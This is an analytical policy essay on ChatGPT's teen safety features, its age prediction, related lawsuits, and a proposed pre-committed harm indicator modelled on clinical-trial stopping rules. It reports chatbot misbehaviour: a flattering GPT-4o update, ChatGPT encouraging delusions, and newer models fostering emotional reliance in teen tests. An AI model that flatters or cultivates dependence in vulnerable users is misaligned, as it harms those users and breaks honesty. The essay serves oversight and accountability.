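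The option to leave the tutoring mode is presented as a matter of teenagers' autonomy, and it lets them overrule a schedule that a parent may have set. That defence is reasonable for a 17-year-old, because a copied essay does limited damage and older teenagers need practice in managing their own work, but it is much less convincing for a 13-year-old. OpenAI's help page correctly describes Study Hours as the time when new chats start in the tutoring mode, so the company can't fairly be accused of hiding the option, but few parents would guess from the name how easy it is to leave.

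### Teenagers who say they are adults

To test age prediction, the researchers opened several accounts for 19-year-olds and used them as young teenagers would. Over seven days they sent about 1,000 prompts about puberty, lockers, summer camp and schoolwork, and said they were 13. ChatGPT sometimes mentioned this age in its replies but never moved the accounts to the teenagers' version.

OpenAI replied that its software deliberately uses several signals and may take up to two weeks, during which users get some extra protections. The test was therefore too short to show that the software would never have caught these accounts. OpenAI also has a good reason not to act on a single sentence, since an adult might be joking or writing a story about a 13-year-old.

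However, OpenAI's reply is hard to reconcile with its earlier promise. The company wrote in *Building towards age prediction* (2025) that it would "default to the under-18 experience" if it was not confident about someone's age, and it repeated the promise in December and January. There is clear reason to doubt the age of a user who is registered as 19 but keeps claiming to be 13. Yet OpenAI says such a user spends up to two weeks with weaker protections than those in ChatGPT for Teens, and the testers saw no sign of any protections. The company's explanation does less to excuse this failure than the other four.

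The institute's funding gives little reason to suspect it of hostility to OpenAI. ABC News' *Some guardrails on ChatGPT for Teens don't work as promised* (2026) reports that Common Sense Media receives money from OpenAI and other technology companies. As an advocacy group, it may still prefer strict rules, and its main recommendation is that OpenAI keep teenagers off ChatGPT until independent tests show that the protections work. That would also deny the features that worked well to teenagers who had come to no harm.

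### Safety claims in court

A week after the institute published its results, eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI. Bernard and Hendrix also describe five private suits from 13 and 14 October, four by or on behalf of people who say ChatGPT harmed them and one proposed class action over children's data. The states mainly allege that OpenAI made unfounded claims of safety, particularly to parents. Whether the protections held is therefore a legal question, because the allegation depends less on whether ChatGPT caused a particular death than on whether the product did what the company said it would.

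On the institute's evidence, the states would find some of OpenAI's claims easier to attack than others. The company promised alerts only in "limited high-risk situations" and admitted from the start that its guardrails could fail. Its rule that ChatGPT should not imply feelings is only an aim. But OpenAI announced eating-disorder alerts on 18 August without telling parents they would have to wait, and the alerts went live on 10 September. Torney told Harrison Dupré (2026), in *OpenAI's "ChatGPT for Teens" Is an "Unsafe" Mess, Testing Finds*, that parents would take the announcement to mean that the chatbot will tell them if their child is in trouble, won't act like a friend and won't simply do the homework. OpenAI's careful wording may protect it from a charge of lying, but it doesn't help a parent who has relied on that impression.

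### Why adults don't get the same protections

Elgan argues that by October 2025 OpenAI had a definition of unhealthy attachment, an estimate of how many users showed it, and a fix. Ten months later, the company gave the fix only to teenagers. Elgan takes the teenagers' version as an admission that OpenAI could protect adults too, calls its appeal to adolescent development a "fig leaf", and thinks it left adults out because attached users are profitable.

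OpenAI cites research on how teenagers differ from adults in risk perception, impulse control, susceptibility to peers and control of their emotions. If those differences are real, the same feature is more likely to hurt a 14-year-old than a 40-year-old, and the 14-year-old's choice to use it is a weaker defence of offering it. Parents also have a say in what their children do that nobody has over an adult. OpenAI can therefore restrict a feature for teenagers without conceding that it should withdraw the feature for adults.

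This answer works for romance, violent fiction and frank talk about sex, which many adults knowingly want. But no adult chooses to have a chatbot miss the signs of psychosis, or to be asked for an app store rating in the middle of a conversation about disordered eating, as one tester was. Fixing these problems wouldn't limit anyone's freedom, so respect for choice gives OpenAI no reason to fix them only for teenagers. OpenAI could also let adults turn on the teenagers' settings for themselves, and a company that believed in choice would have little reason to refuse them that option.

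Elgan also assumes that the fix works. It largely does for romantic role-play, where OpenAI has openly said that it wants adults to have more freedom. But the institute found that ChatGPT talked to teenagers in much the same friendly way after the launch as before. If OpenAI can't yet stop ChatGPT from sounding like a 13-year-old's friend, it isn't withholding a working fix for attachment from adults.

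## What a harm indicator fixed in advance must contain

OpenAI and the Youth AI Safety Institute disagree about whether ChatGPT's parental alerts work, partly because they never agreed beforehand how long accounts must stay linked before a missing alert counts as a failure. Similar disputes arise in the other cases. After the event, a company can dispute what counted as evidence, as OpenAI did when it said no tester had explicitly flagged sycophancy. A critic can also choose an earlier starting date, which lengthens OpenAI's delay in addressing its flattering update from 5 days to as many as 59.

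Hindsight also lets both sides choose the measure. Suppose a critic looks through ten unrelated measures of users' well-being, each with a 5% chance of looking alarming by luck alone. The chance that at least one of them does is

1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 40%

A company that searches ten measures of harm for a reassuring figure will almost always find one. *Retroactive If-Then Commitments*, an essay on the risks of advanced AI, illustrates the temptation to choose indicators after the fact. It proposes that AI companies act as if they had promised some years ago to pause when models showed certain warning signs, such as apparent deception, and argues that models have since shown nearly all of them. Many people might well have signed such a list in 2020, but the essay's list was written after the events.

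### The eight parts of the rule

A *pre-committed harm indicator* is a measure of harm that a company publishes before the evidence arrives, along with a threshold and the action it will take if the threshold is crossed. AI companies already use this format in their policies on catastrophic risks. In the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), Holden Karnofsky describes promises of the form "if a model can do X, safeguards Y must be in place", with a delay if the safeguards aren't ready. One of his examples of X is walking a novice through building a weapon of mass destruction. For a chatbot that people already use, X would be a level of harm among users rather than an ability of the model.

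A usable rule has eight parts:

1. The measure is what the company counts, under a written definition. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) offers a well-formed question: when US users seek support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm, in how many conversations per calendar year do chatbots encourage those thoughts or fail to discourage them?
2. The population is the group in which the company counts. A low rate among all users can hide a high one among people who chat for hours a day, so heavy users may need a figure of their own.
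3. The baseline is the level at the start, measured in the same way as every later level. A search of an international incident database for the same framework found 8 matching reports in 2024 and 77 in 2025. Some of that increase may be due to reporters looking harder after the first lawsuits, so these counts would make a poor baseline.
4. The threshold is the level at which the company must act.
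5. The deadline is how long it has to act.
6. The action is a specific change to a specific feature. A promise to "take appropriate steps" would leave everything still to decide.
7. The checker is someone outside the company who can see enough of the data to confirm the result.
8. The revision procedure states who may change the rule, with how much notice, and what happens if the measure has already crossed the threshold.

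A metric that a company merely publishes has only the first few parts of an indicator fixed in advance. OpenAI's October 2025 estimates specified a measure and a population, and they could serve as a baseline. But they had no threshold, so no later figure could show that OpenAI had broken a commitment. OpenAI also warned that future measurements might not be directly comparable, which would let it attribute any rise to a change of method. Policies on catastrophic risk can lack numerical thresholds too. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scores companies on whether their risk indicators have quantitative thresholds, and it gave one provider 0%.

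### How medical researchers decide when to stop

People who run clinical trials have a similar problem. They may believe in the treatment, the sponsor may have a lot of money in it, and it may be killing some of the patients. Many trials therefore have a data monitoring committee, a group of outside experts who see the results as they accumulate and recommend whether to continue. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) draft guidance *Use of Data Monitoring Committees in Clinical Trials* (2024) recommends that members have no continuing financial ties to a commercial sponsor beyond their pay for the work, and considers people with strong views on the treatment usually unsuitable. Members should agree to a written charter before anyone analyses interim results. The FDA usually considers it right to require less proof to stop a trial for harm than for benefit.

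The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial shows how this works. In the 1980s, doctors knew that heart attack survivors with frequent extra heartbeats were more likely to die. Two drugs, encainide and flecainide, suppressed those beats very well, so doctors widely believed they would save lives. The National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute, a US government body, sponsored the trial, which tested both drugs and a third, moricizine.

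*The Data Monitoring Experience in the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial*, by DeMets and Friedman, describes the trial's design. The investigators planned to enrol 4,400 patients. Each patient first tried one or more of the drugs, and those whose extra heartbeats fell by at least 80% entered the main trial. The investigators then randomly assigned them to either the drug that had reduced their extra beats or a matching placebo, and compared the number of sudden deaths in the two groups.

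An independent board met in March 1987, three months before enrolment began. The investigators had planned to test only for benefit, but the board added a stopping boundary for harm, which is a limit on the difference between the groups at each look at the data. Each extra look raises the risk that an alarming gap will appear by chance, so the method divides a fixed total risk of a false alarm, here 2.5%, among all the looks. The board called the boundary for harm "advisory" to keep some room for judgement.

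The board saw its first results in September 1988. One group had 3 sudden deaths among 576 patients and the other had 19 among 571. Members had chosen not to know which group was taking the drugs. These deaths were only about 5% of the number that the trial expected in the end, so the board made no recommendation and planned to meet again in six months. By April 1989 the gap had crossed the boundary. The investigators' *Preliminary report* (1989) gives the results for the two drugs:

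| | Encainide or flecainide | Placebo |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 730 | 725 |
| Deaths from arrhythmia and non-fatal cardiac arrests | 33 (4.5%) | 9 (1.2%) |
| Deaths from any cause | 56 (7.7%) | 22 (3.0%) |

The board recommended dropping both drugs and notified the sponsor the same day. Moricizine stayed in a redesigned trial until July 1991, when the board recommended ending that trial.

DeMets and Friedman point out that 3 deaths against 19 would have crossed the boundary in September 1988. But clinics had been slow to report, and a full count at that time would have been 10 against 22, which would not have crossed it. If the board had stopped the trial on the first figures, it would have seen its evidence weaken as the late reports arrived. The board had no stake in the drugs, yet seven months passed between the first alarming figures and its decision. A similar delay at a chatbot company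 isn't proof of bad faith if the company spends the time checking its data. Setting the boundary in advance was still valuable. Almost everyone had expected the drugs to help, so without it the board would have had to invent a standard for harm after seeing the deaths.

### Where chatbots differ from drugs

The arrhythmia trial's board could blame the drugs because similar patients were taking a placebo. A chatbot company that gives a feature to everyone at once has no comparison group, but it could create one by withholding the feature from a random group of users for a few months. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between rates of 0.15% and 0.20%, it would need about 110,000 people in each group, even if its detector made no errors. The total, about 220,000 people, is 50 times the planned size of the arrhythmia trial but less than 0.03% of the people who used ChatGPT each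 week in October 2025.

A drug trial tests the same drug from beginning to end, whereas a company may replace its model before a six-month comparison is over. A rule that covers only one model would lapse with the next release. The rule should therefore cover the feature and its users, and the company should record the date of every model update so that outsiders can see whether the rate of harm jumped afterward.

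Unlike a trial, a popular chatbot has no end date, and some of its users are always in distress. In *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) tested rules for reporting AI incidents on ten cases and found that rules written for single events handle this badly. Such a rule either fires constantly, because every case of distress triggers it, or never fires, because no single case is serious enough. They recommend copying banks, which expect some fraud and escalate when losses exceed a preset tolerance. For chatbots, the trigger would be an abnormal change in the rate, severity or distribution of harm. They also want developers to agree on definitions first, since otherwise each company in effect sets its own baseline.

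A trigger based only on change treats the starting level of harm as acceptable. If a companion chatbot made 5% of its users dependent from the first day and the rate never moved, the company would never have to act. The trigger therefore also needs a fixed ceiling or a comparison with people who don't have the feature.

### A worked example

The rule below is illustrative. Only the baseline, OpenAI's 0.15% estimate for emotional attachment, comes from a real company.

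| Part | Illustrative rule |
|---|---|
| Measure | Share of users whose chats show signs of emotional reliance, corrected for the classifier's errors |
| Population | Random sample of adults who used the chatbot that week, drawn every three months |
| Baseline | 0.15% |
| Threshold | 0.20%, confirmed by a second sample a week later |
| Deadline | 14 days after the second sample |
| Action | Turn off the companion personality by default; adults can turn it back on after reading the finding |
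| Checker | Outside statisticians with no other financial ties to the company, who draw the samples and publish the results |
| Revision | 90 days' public notice; no change while the company is confirming or acting on a crossing |

The action leaves adults a choice and gives them the information they need to make it. Someone who has become dependent may turn the personality straight back on, so the company would need to take a further step if the rate stayed high.

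The sample has to be large enough to distinguish 0.20% from 0.15%. The standard error is the typical amount by which a random sample misses the true rate. For a true rate *p* and a sample of *n* people, it is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). With a perfect detector:

10,000 users: standard error ≈ 0.039%, so the gap is 0.05 / 0.039 ≈ 1.3 standard errors

100,000 users: standard error ≈ 0.012%, so the gap is about 4.1 standard errors

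In the smaller sample, the company would expect to find 15 people with signs of reliance, and 20 would cross the threshold. Chance alone would produce 20 or more about 12% of the time. If the company acted on a single sample each quarter, it would have a 41% chance of at least one false alarm in a year when nothing had changed. In the larger sample, it would expect 150 people, and 200 would cross the threshold. Chance alone would produce 200 or more in fewer than one in 10,000 samples.

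A larger sample doesn't help if the true rate is exactly 0.20%, because the result will still fall below the threshold about half the time. The company can leave a buffer by setting the trigger somewhat below the level it considers unacceptable, as Karnofsky's paper suggests for dangerous capabilities.

No team could carefully read the chats of 100,000 people every quarter, so the company would use a classifier, software that sorts chats into those with signs of reliance and those without. Suppose it has a sensitivity of 80%, meaning that it catches 80% of the people who show signs, and a specificity of 99.9%, meaning that it correctly clears 99.9% of everyone else. At the baseline, a sample of 100,000 contains 150 people with signs of reliance:

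150 × 0.8 = 120 correct flags

99,850 × 0.001 ≈ 100 false flags

120 / 220 ≈ 55% of flags correct

The classifier flags about 0.22% of users, which is already above the threshold although nothing has happened. The company therefore has to correct for its errors:

corrected rate = (share flagged − false-flag rate) / (sensitivity − false-flag rate) = (0.22% − 0.1%) / (0.8 − 0.001) ≈ 0.15%

The false flags also add random variation, which shrinks the gap in the sample of 100,000 from 4.1 standard errors to about 2.7. The company would need about 230,000 users to get back to 4.1.

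The correction works only if the classifier's error rates stay the same. If its specificity slipped from 99.9% to 99.85%, the corrected rate would rise to about 0.21% and cross the threshold, even if the users had not changed. Classifiers can do much worse than that on unfamiliar material. In *Measuring Risk, Not Harm*, Akpinar, Kim and colleagues (2026) built detectors at Microsoft for eight risky chatbot behaviours, such as claiming to have emotions. On test data, about 76% of their simplest detector's flags were correct. On real conversations with the companion app Replika, the figure was about 38%, though it comes from a small sample and covers only six of the behaviours.

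The checkers should therefore have people reread a random selection of flagged and unflagged chats before each report. Human readers also disagree, though. In *Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use* (2026), raters judged whether delusions were present in 185 reports of harm, and their agreement was only 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Those reports were brief and written after the fact, so full chat logs might be easier to judge, but a vague definition of emotional reliance would still cause considerable disagreement.

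### Objections to fixing the rule in advance

A company could choose a threshold so high that it would never have to act. With 800 million weekly users, even a threshold of 0.20% would allow 400,000 more people to show signs of reliance before the company had to respond, and 0.50% would allow 2.8 million more. The Midas Project's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* criticizes companies for writing the standards that others then grade them against. Fixing the threshold in advance doesn't stop a company from setting it too high, but it lets critics ask, before the company has a bad result to defend, why 2.8 million is tolerable.

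The choice of threshold is also evidence about the company. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 60% of sincere companies would adopt a strict rule that could force them to remove a popular feature, and that 10% of rationalizing companies would. An observer who began 50% confident in a company's sincerity should be about 86% confident after seeing it adopt such a rule. Following the rule later, when the measure crosses the threshold, is weaker evidence, because breaking a public promise would embarrass either kind of company.

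Another objection is Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure tends to stop working once people make it a target. A company could train its chatbot to change the subject whenever a user expresses affection. Fewer chats would show signs of reliance, but the users might be just as dependent. The arrhythmia drugs show the danger of relying on such measures. More patients died even though the drugs suppressed the extra heartbeats, which doctors had treated as a stand-in for survival.

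The company could make the indicator harder to game by adding a second measure that it can't improve just by retraining the model. For example, outside researchers could ask a random group of users how often they see friends and whether they have tried and failed to cut down on using the chatbot. Akpinar and colleagues instead count what the chatbot does, such as asking a user to stay because it would be lonely. A company that reduces this count has at least removed some manipulative replies. But Akpinar and colleagues acknowledge that researchers still have to establish which patterns of replies predict harm to users.

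Random variation could also trigger an unnecessary restriction, and the calculation for 10,000 users shows that this risk is real. But a chatbot company can check an alarm by drawing a new sample within days, while the arrhythmia board had to wait for more patients to die. The probability that two separate samples of 10,000 both exceed the threshold by chance is under 2%. The response to an alarm can also be mild. The FDA lists several steps short of ending a trial, including a lower dose, stricter entry criteria and a warning to participants. Adults lose very little if a false alarm turns off a personality they can restore in a minute.

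Harms that nobody foresaw are harder to cover. In April 2025 OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy, and an indicator for emotional reliance would not have counted people whose delusions ChatGPT encouraged. No list of measures will be complete, but a company can commit in advance to a procedure, such as publishing an investigation within 60 days whenever 20 people independently report the same new kind of harm. *An Echo Chamber of One* (2026) suggests adapting Britain's Yellow Card scheme, a formal system for reporting the side effects of medicines, to mental health harms from AI.

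The arrhythmia board also faced a possible harm that its original plan didn't cover. More patients than expected seemed to be dying while first trying the drugs, before the main trial began, and nobody in that phase was taking a placebo. When the investigators redesigned the trial for moricizine, they added a placebo group to the first two weeks. By July 1991, 15 patients in that phase had died suddenly on the drug and 3 on placebo. A fixed rule for known harms therefore works best alongside people with the authority to look for new ones.

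The most damaging objection is that a company can rewrite its rule. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Anthropic's policy on catastrophic risks once committed it to pause development if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place in time. Anthropic substantially changed the policy in February 2026. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz writes that the company abandoned many earlier commitments and cited competition as a reason. He reports that Holden Karnofsky, who had helped develop the idea of if-then commitments, backed the change and now considers the strategy of specific commitments a mistake.

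Competition gives companies less reason to avoid a harm indicator for a chatbot than to avoid pausing their most advanced research. Some users might move to a less careful rival, but a company gives up far less by changing one default. Companies need some freedom to revise the indicator, because definitions improve and early thresholds may prove badly wrong. If they couldn't revise it, they might not commit to one at all.

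A better safeguard is to make every revision easy to see. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) includes a dated changelog that goes back to the first version in September 2023, so outsiders can at least tell when a promise changed. Publishing a new version isn't enough if readers have to find the deletions themselves. Fortune (2025) reports that when OpenAI updated its framework for catastrophic risks in April 2025, some specialists praised it for doing so openly, but Steven Adler accused it of "quietly reducing its safety commitments". He had noticed that the new version no longer required safety tests of fine-tuned models (models given further training for a particular purpose).

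Each time a company revises a harm indicator, it should list what the revision removes and report the old measure alongside the new one for at least two quarters. Outsiders could then tell whether a fall in the rate came from a change in the product or from the new definition. They could also compare the date of the revision with the results. If the company raised its threshold just after the rate began to rise, they would have good reason to treat that as a refusal to act.

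## Whether existing indicators bind the companies that publish them

In May 2025, three days after it finished withdrawing the update that made its model flatter users, OpenAI promised that its safety review would formally treat hallucination, deception, reliability and personality as "blocking concerns", meaning that problems with them could stop a launch. It also committed to blocking launches based on "proxy measurements or qualitative signals", even when A/B tests looked good, which addressed in advance the excuse that such problems are hard to measure.

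The promise to block a launch included an action and a deadline, since the blocking has to happen before the launch, but no measure or threshold for when to block. A manager who launched a model despite testers' doubts could therefore truthfully say that the review had considered the doubts and found them too slight.

Outsiders also have trouble seeing when the promise works. OpenAI publishes a system card, its report on a model's safety tests, when it releases the model. If staff hold a model back because of its personality, there is usually no card, so the public record is bound to contain more of the promise's failures than its successes. A launch that OpenAI stopped over security did become public. Hale (2026), in *OpenAI pulls new AI model release following widespread security worries*, reports that the company withdrew the release in September 2026 and that GPT-6.1 would probably arrive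 late. OpenAI can evidently stop a launch when it is worried enough, but there seems to be no similar report of a launch stopped over emotional reliance.

### How the tests for emotional reliance work

Five months after the promise, OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) introduced a measure based on two sets of test conversations. The emotional-reliance set checks whether a model's responses break OpenAI's policies on unhealthy dependence on or attachment to ChatGPT. The mental-health set checks for policy violations in conversations where a user shows signs of delusions, psychosis or mania.

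The score, called not_unsafe, is the share of answers that do not break the relevant policy, so a perfect model would score 1. A language model does the grading. OpenAI compared the version of GPT-5 from 15 August with the update it released on 3 October:

| Test set | 15 August | 3 October | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mental health | 0.273 | 0.926 | 0.653 |
| Emotional reliance | 0.507 | 0.976 | 0.469 |
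| Instructions for self-harm | 0.805 | 0.890 | 0.085 |
| Intent to self-harm | 0.874 | 0.933 | 0.059 |

The two self-harm tests were older, but the other two did not exist when OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August. The company ran them on that version afterwards. OpenAI had promised three months before the launch to block releases over a model's behaviour, but it released GPT-5 without the two tests that would have been most useful for keeping that promise.

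The jump in the new scores probably overstates the improvement, because OpenAI built the sets around cases that its existing models were handling badly. Suppose a model fails at random on one prompt in five, and staff give the prompts it failed to a second model with the same failure rate. The first model scores 0 on them because they were chosen from its failures, while the second scores about 0.8. OpenAI's sets are much less extreme than that, and the company had also worked with more than 170 mental health experts on the update, so a good part of the gain is likely to be real, but the selection of prompts must account for some of it.

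A model can also score high with answers that are cold or useless, as long as they break no policy. Because the prompts are deliberately hard, a score of 0.9 does not mean that one in ten ordinary conversations goes wrong. The test is useful mainly for comparing one model with the next.

In a statement quoted in *AI Craziness Mitigation Efforts*, OpenAI said it was adding emotional reliance and non-suicidal mental health emergencies to its standard safety tests for future releases. Its May 2025 promise already included an action and now had a measure and a baseline too, but it still lacked a minimum score that a model had to reach before launch.

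### A worse result on self-harm

The missing threshold mattered in August 2026, when OpenAI replaced ChatGPT's default models. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026) describes a newer, harder test in which software simulates a troubled user and replies to what the model writes. Graders check each of the model's messages, and the score is the share that comply with policy. GPT-5.6 Sol did about as well as its predecessor on mental health and emotional reliance, but worse on self-harm by a statistically significant margin.

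OpenAI launched the model anyway because it had seen no increase in undesirable responses on self-harm when it tested the model on real users. It promised to keep monitoring and to investigate why the two kinds of test gave different results.

This is close to the situation that the May 2025 promise was about. A proxy measurement looked bad, a trial on users looked good, and OpenAI went with the trial. The August 2026 trial was probably better than the one in April 2025, though, because OpenAI checked for bad answers instead of relying largely on whether people liked the model. A company should be allowed to overrule a simulation with good evidence from real conversations.

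The strength of the evidence depends on the size of the trial, which OpenAI's explanation leaves out. The company estimates that about 0.15% of weekly users have conversations with signs of suicidal planning. Suppose the old model gave 2% of these users a harmful answer and the new one gave 3%. With 100,000 users on each model, each group would include about 150 such people, and OpenAI would expect 3 harmful answers from the old model and 4 or 5 from the new one, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. With 10 million users on each, it would expect 300 and 450, and the difference would be hard to miss.

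The scoring can also make long conversations look safer than they are. If a model complies in 95% of its messages and its failures are independent, the chance of at least one failure in 20 messages is

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%

Failures tend to cluster in the same conversations, so the true figure would be lower. But for someone in danger, one terrible message may matter more than the 19 acceptable ones. A threshold for this test would have to specify which of the two rates it applies to.

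### Teenagers' scores in October 2026

The August card was also the first to include separate tests for under-18s. OpenAI's policies on emotional reliance, sexual content and eating disorders are stricter for teenagers, so an answer that passes for an adult can fail for a 14-year-old. The teenage scores are therefore not comparable with the adult ones from 2025. In August, OpenAI found no statistically significant difference between the new models and the old on these tests. In September, OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* reported that the company's new flagship model applied age-appropriate limits more consistently than GPT-5.6 Sol had.

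Then the scores of two other models dropped. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) is the system card for an update of 7 October, and under-18s again have their own section in it. These are the reported falls, with the failure rates they imply:

| Test for under-18s | Model | Earlier score | October score | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional reliance | GPT-6 Sol | 0.921 | 0.770 | 7.9% → 23.0% |
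| Emotional reliance | GPT-6 Luna | 0.927 | 0.734 | 7.3% → 26.6% |
| Sexual content | GPT-6 Luna | 0.984 | 0.904 | 1.6% → 9.6% |

Failures on emotional reliance roughly tripled for Sol and rose more than threefold for Luna. These increases are unlikely to be due to chance. Even if the test had only 100 prompts, the 0.151 drop in Sol's score would be about three standard errors, and Luna's score dropped further.

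OpenAI released both models. It reportedly said that the test is too sensitive to harmless nicknames, that the scores do not account for a separate filter that protects users, and that the prompts are deliberately hard.

If earlier models answered the same prompts, the difficulty of those prompts can explain a low score but not a drop. If anything, the difficulty makes a drop more surprising. When staff build a test around older models' failures, a new model has an advantage because its weaknesses will be partly different.

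A better argument is that teenagers see only filtered output, while OpenAI ran these tests on the model without the filter, as it has openly said. But a filter that was already in place reduces the failures of both the old model and the new one, and OpenAI was already using such a filter for graphic erotic content in August. If the filter caught 90% of sexual content, Luna's visible failures on the test would still rise sixfold, from 0.16% to 0.96%. To keep them at 0.16%, the filter would have to catch more than 98% of the new model's failures. Emotional reliance is also much harder to filter, because a sentence such as "I'm always here for you" is harmless in most conversations and a problem only in some.

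The remaining explanation is nicknames. A grader that fails an answer whenever a chatbot calls someone "buddy" would be a bad grader, and this may explain most of the fall. For nicknames to explain all of it, though, about two thirds of Sol's failed answers (15.1 of 23.0 percentage points) and nearly three quarters of Luna's would have to be harmless. OpenAI could have had people read the failed answers and count the harmless ones in an afternoon or two, then published that number instead of an explanation. Whether a nickname is harmless also depends on the nickname, and on whether a lonely 13-year-old is hearing it for the first time or every night. OpenAI's own rules for teenagers discourage ChatGPT from acting like a friend.

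OpenAI deserves some credit for publishing these scores, since no law required it to and it could have avoided having to explain them by not testing. But the decision to launch is hard to reconcile with the May 2025 promise, which was meant for cases where an imperfect measure indicates a problem.

### What a threshold would have changed

Suppose OpenAI had published a rule in August that if a new model scores below 0.90 on any test for under-18s, or more than 0.05 below its predecessor, teenagers stay on the old model until outside readers have checked the failed answers. Sol and Luna would have broken both limits on the emotional reliance test. Luna's score of 0.904 for sexual content would have met the first limit but not the second, which is a reason to have both.

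Adults would have received the new models on the same day as before, while teenagers would have waited, perhaps for two weeks. OpenAI could have managed this without much trouble, since in August it was already running different versions of GPT-5.6 Sol in ChatGPT and in Codex, its coding tool. If the readers had found mostly harmless nicknames, teenagers would have gone two weeks without a somewhat better model, and OpenAI would have gained a better grader. If they had found the chatbot encouraging children to depend on it, the rule would have kept that model from teenagers.

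So the rule would have changed the decision for teenagers, at least for a while. It would also have required OpenAI to convince readers of its reasons before going ahead. Without it, OpenAI could give those reasons in the same document that announced the release, and didn't have to persuade anyone.

A company intent on launching could have set the floor at 0.70, and both models would have passed. But it would have had to propose that number in August, when its models were scoring above 0.9, and explain to parents why the floor was so far below those scores.

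A recovery in scores is also easy to misjudge. OpenAI's next card, *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), came out on 26 October, covers GPT-6.1 Terra and has its own section on under-18s. A good score for Terra would be weak evidence about Sol and Luna, which are different models. Even a better score for Sol would be ambiguous if OpenAI had meanwhile changed the grader to ignore nicknames, because the score would rise without any change in what teenagers read. OpenAI warns against comparing scores across cards, since its policies, graders and prompts all change.

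### Thresholds for weapons but not for attachment

OpenAI handles the risk of biological weapons differently. Its Preparedness Framework, its policy on severe harms, defines two levels of danger. A model has High capability if it could give a novice meaningful help in creating a known severe threat. It reaches Critical if it could enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or could carry out the whole process without human intervention.

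For the August models, staff ran four tests of laboratory skill, such as finding the mistake in a virology experiment. Each test had an "indicative" threshold. Both models exceeded three of the four, so OpenAI treated them as High and applied the safeguards this level requires. Neither exceeded any threshold for Critical. OpenAI also treated both models as High in cybersecurity.

These thresholds leave room for judgement, much like the arrhythmia board's "advisory" boundary. OpenAI applied the biological safeguards even though one of the four tests was reassuring. But when it was in doubt about emotional reliance in October, it chose to launch.

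In May 2025, Anthropic released its Claude Opus 4 model under stricter protections because it could no longer rule out that the model had crossed the company's threshold for help with chemical, biological and similar weapons. It had not established that the model was dangerous. Anthropic has since weakened some of its other commitments.

These thresholds work partly because a company can still sell a model that crosses one. A model rated High goes on sale with safeguards that most customers never notice. Companies would find a threshold for emotional reliance easier to keep if crossing it led first to a milder personality or delayed access for teenagers, with cancellation only as a last resort.

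The comparison also supports part of OpenAI's defence. When assessing biological risk, the company judges the model and its safeguards together, so it can reasonably want credit for a filter on sexual content. But for biology it also commits to safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk, and nothing similar obliges it to show that the filter is good enough for teenagers.

Companies might reply that a pandemic could kill millions, while emotional harm is milder and harder to define. The difference in severity justifies spending more on biology, but the difficulty of measuring emotional harm is a weaker excuse. Nobody can count biological attacks by ChatGPT users to see whether a safeguard works, so OpenAI has to rely on exam questions about virology. Emotional reliance is common enough that the company can estimate how many users show it each week.

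No major deployer appears to have published a level of emotional harm that would stop or change a release. Google has come closest by adding harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework in September 2025, but the threshold concerns models powerful enough to change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings and cause harm on a severe scale. A chatbot that made thousands of teenagers dependent on it would probably not meet that threshold. Meta's equivalent policy, from February 2025, covers cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons.

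The first version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework included a threshold for a related risk, persuasion, which it rated by a model's power to change what people believe. OpenAI dropped that category in April 2025 and said it would handle the risk through its usage rules and the Model Spec. Nine days later, it began to roll out the flattering version of GPT-4o. The old category would not have caught that model, because flattery mostly confirms what people already believe. But the timing shows how little OpenAI's formal safeguards then covered a chatbot's effects on its users.

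*Inside Character.AI and OpenAI's policy changes to protect younger and vulnerable users* reports that when the companion app Character.AI announced the end of open-ended chat for teenagers, it also said it would set up an independent AI Safety Lab to work with other organizations on safety in AI entertainment. The lab could have checked a harm indicator, but the company did not give it one to check, and within a year it was bankrupt.

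Constantin (2026) reports in *ChatGPT teen safety* that OpenAI will publish a Community Safety Report in 2027. If the report gives the rate of emotional reliance among teenagers every year, measured in the same way, outsiders will be able to track it, but they will still have no agreed level at which to object.

### What the law requires

New York and California were the first American states to pass laws specifically on companion chatbots, and others, including Washington and Oregon, followed in 2026. California's SB 243, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in October 2025, took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to systems that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over many conversations, a definition that may well include ChatGPT. Operators must have and publish a procedure to prevent their chatbots from producing content about suicide and self-harm. The procedure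 must include referring users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service. If operators know that a user is a minor, they must remind the user at least every three hours that the chatbot is not human and that they should take a break. They must also take reasonable measures against sexually explicit material.

The reporting duty starts on 1 July 2027. Each year, operators must tell California's Office of Suicide Prevention how many crisis referrals they issued in the previous calendar year. They must also describe how they detect and respond to users' suicidal thoughts, and must use evidence-based methods to measure those thoughts. The office will publish the data on its website. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for their losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

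SB 243 requires companies to take some actions and make a disclosure, but it sets no threshold for harm. A company could report ten times as many referrals in 2028 as in 2027 without having to change its chatbot.

New York's law on AI companions has been in force since November 2025 and requires less information. Operators must have a procedure for detecting suicidal thoughts and referring users to crisis services. They must also tell users that they are not talking to a human, at the start of an interaction and at least every three hours during it. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $15,000 a day. The law requires no regular report, so outsiders will learn whether the referrals work only if someone tests them or a case goes to court.

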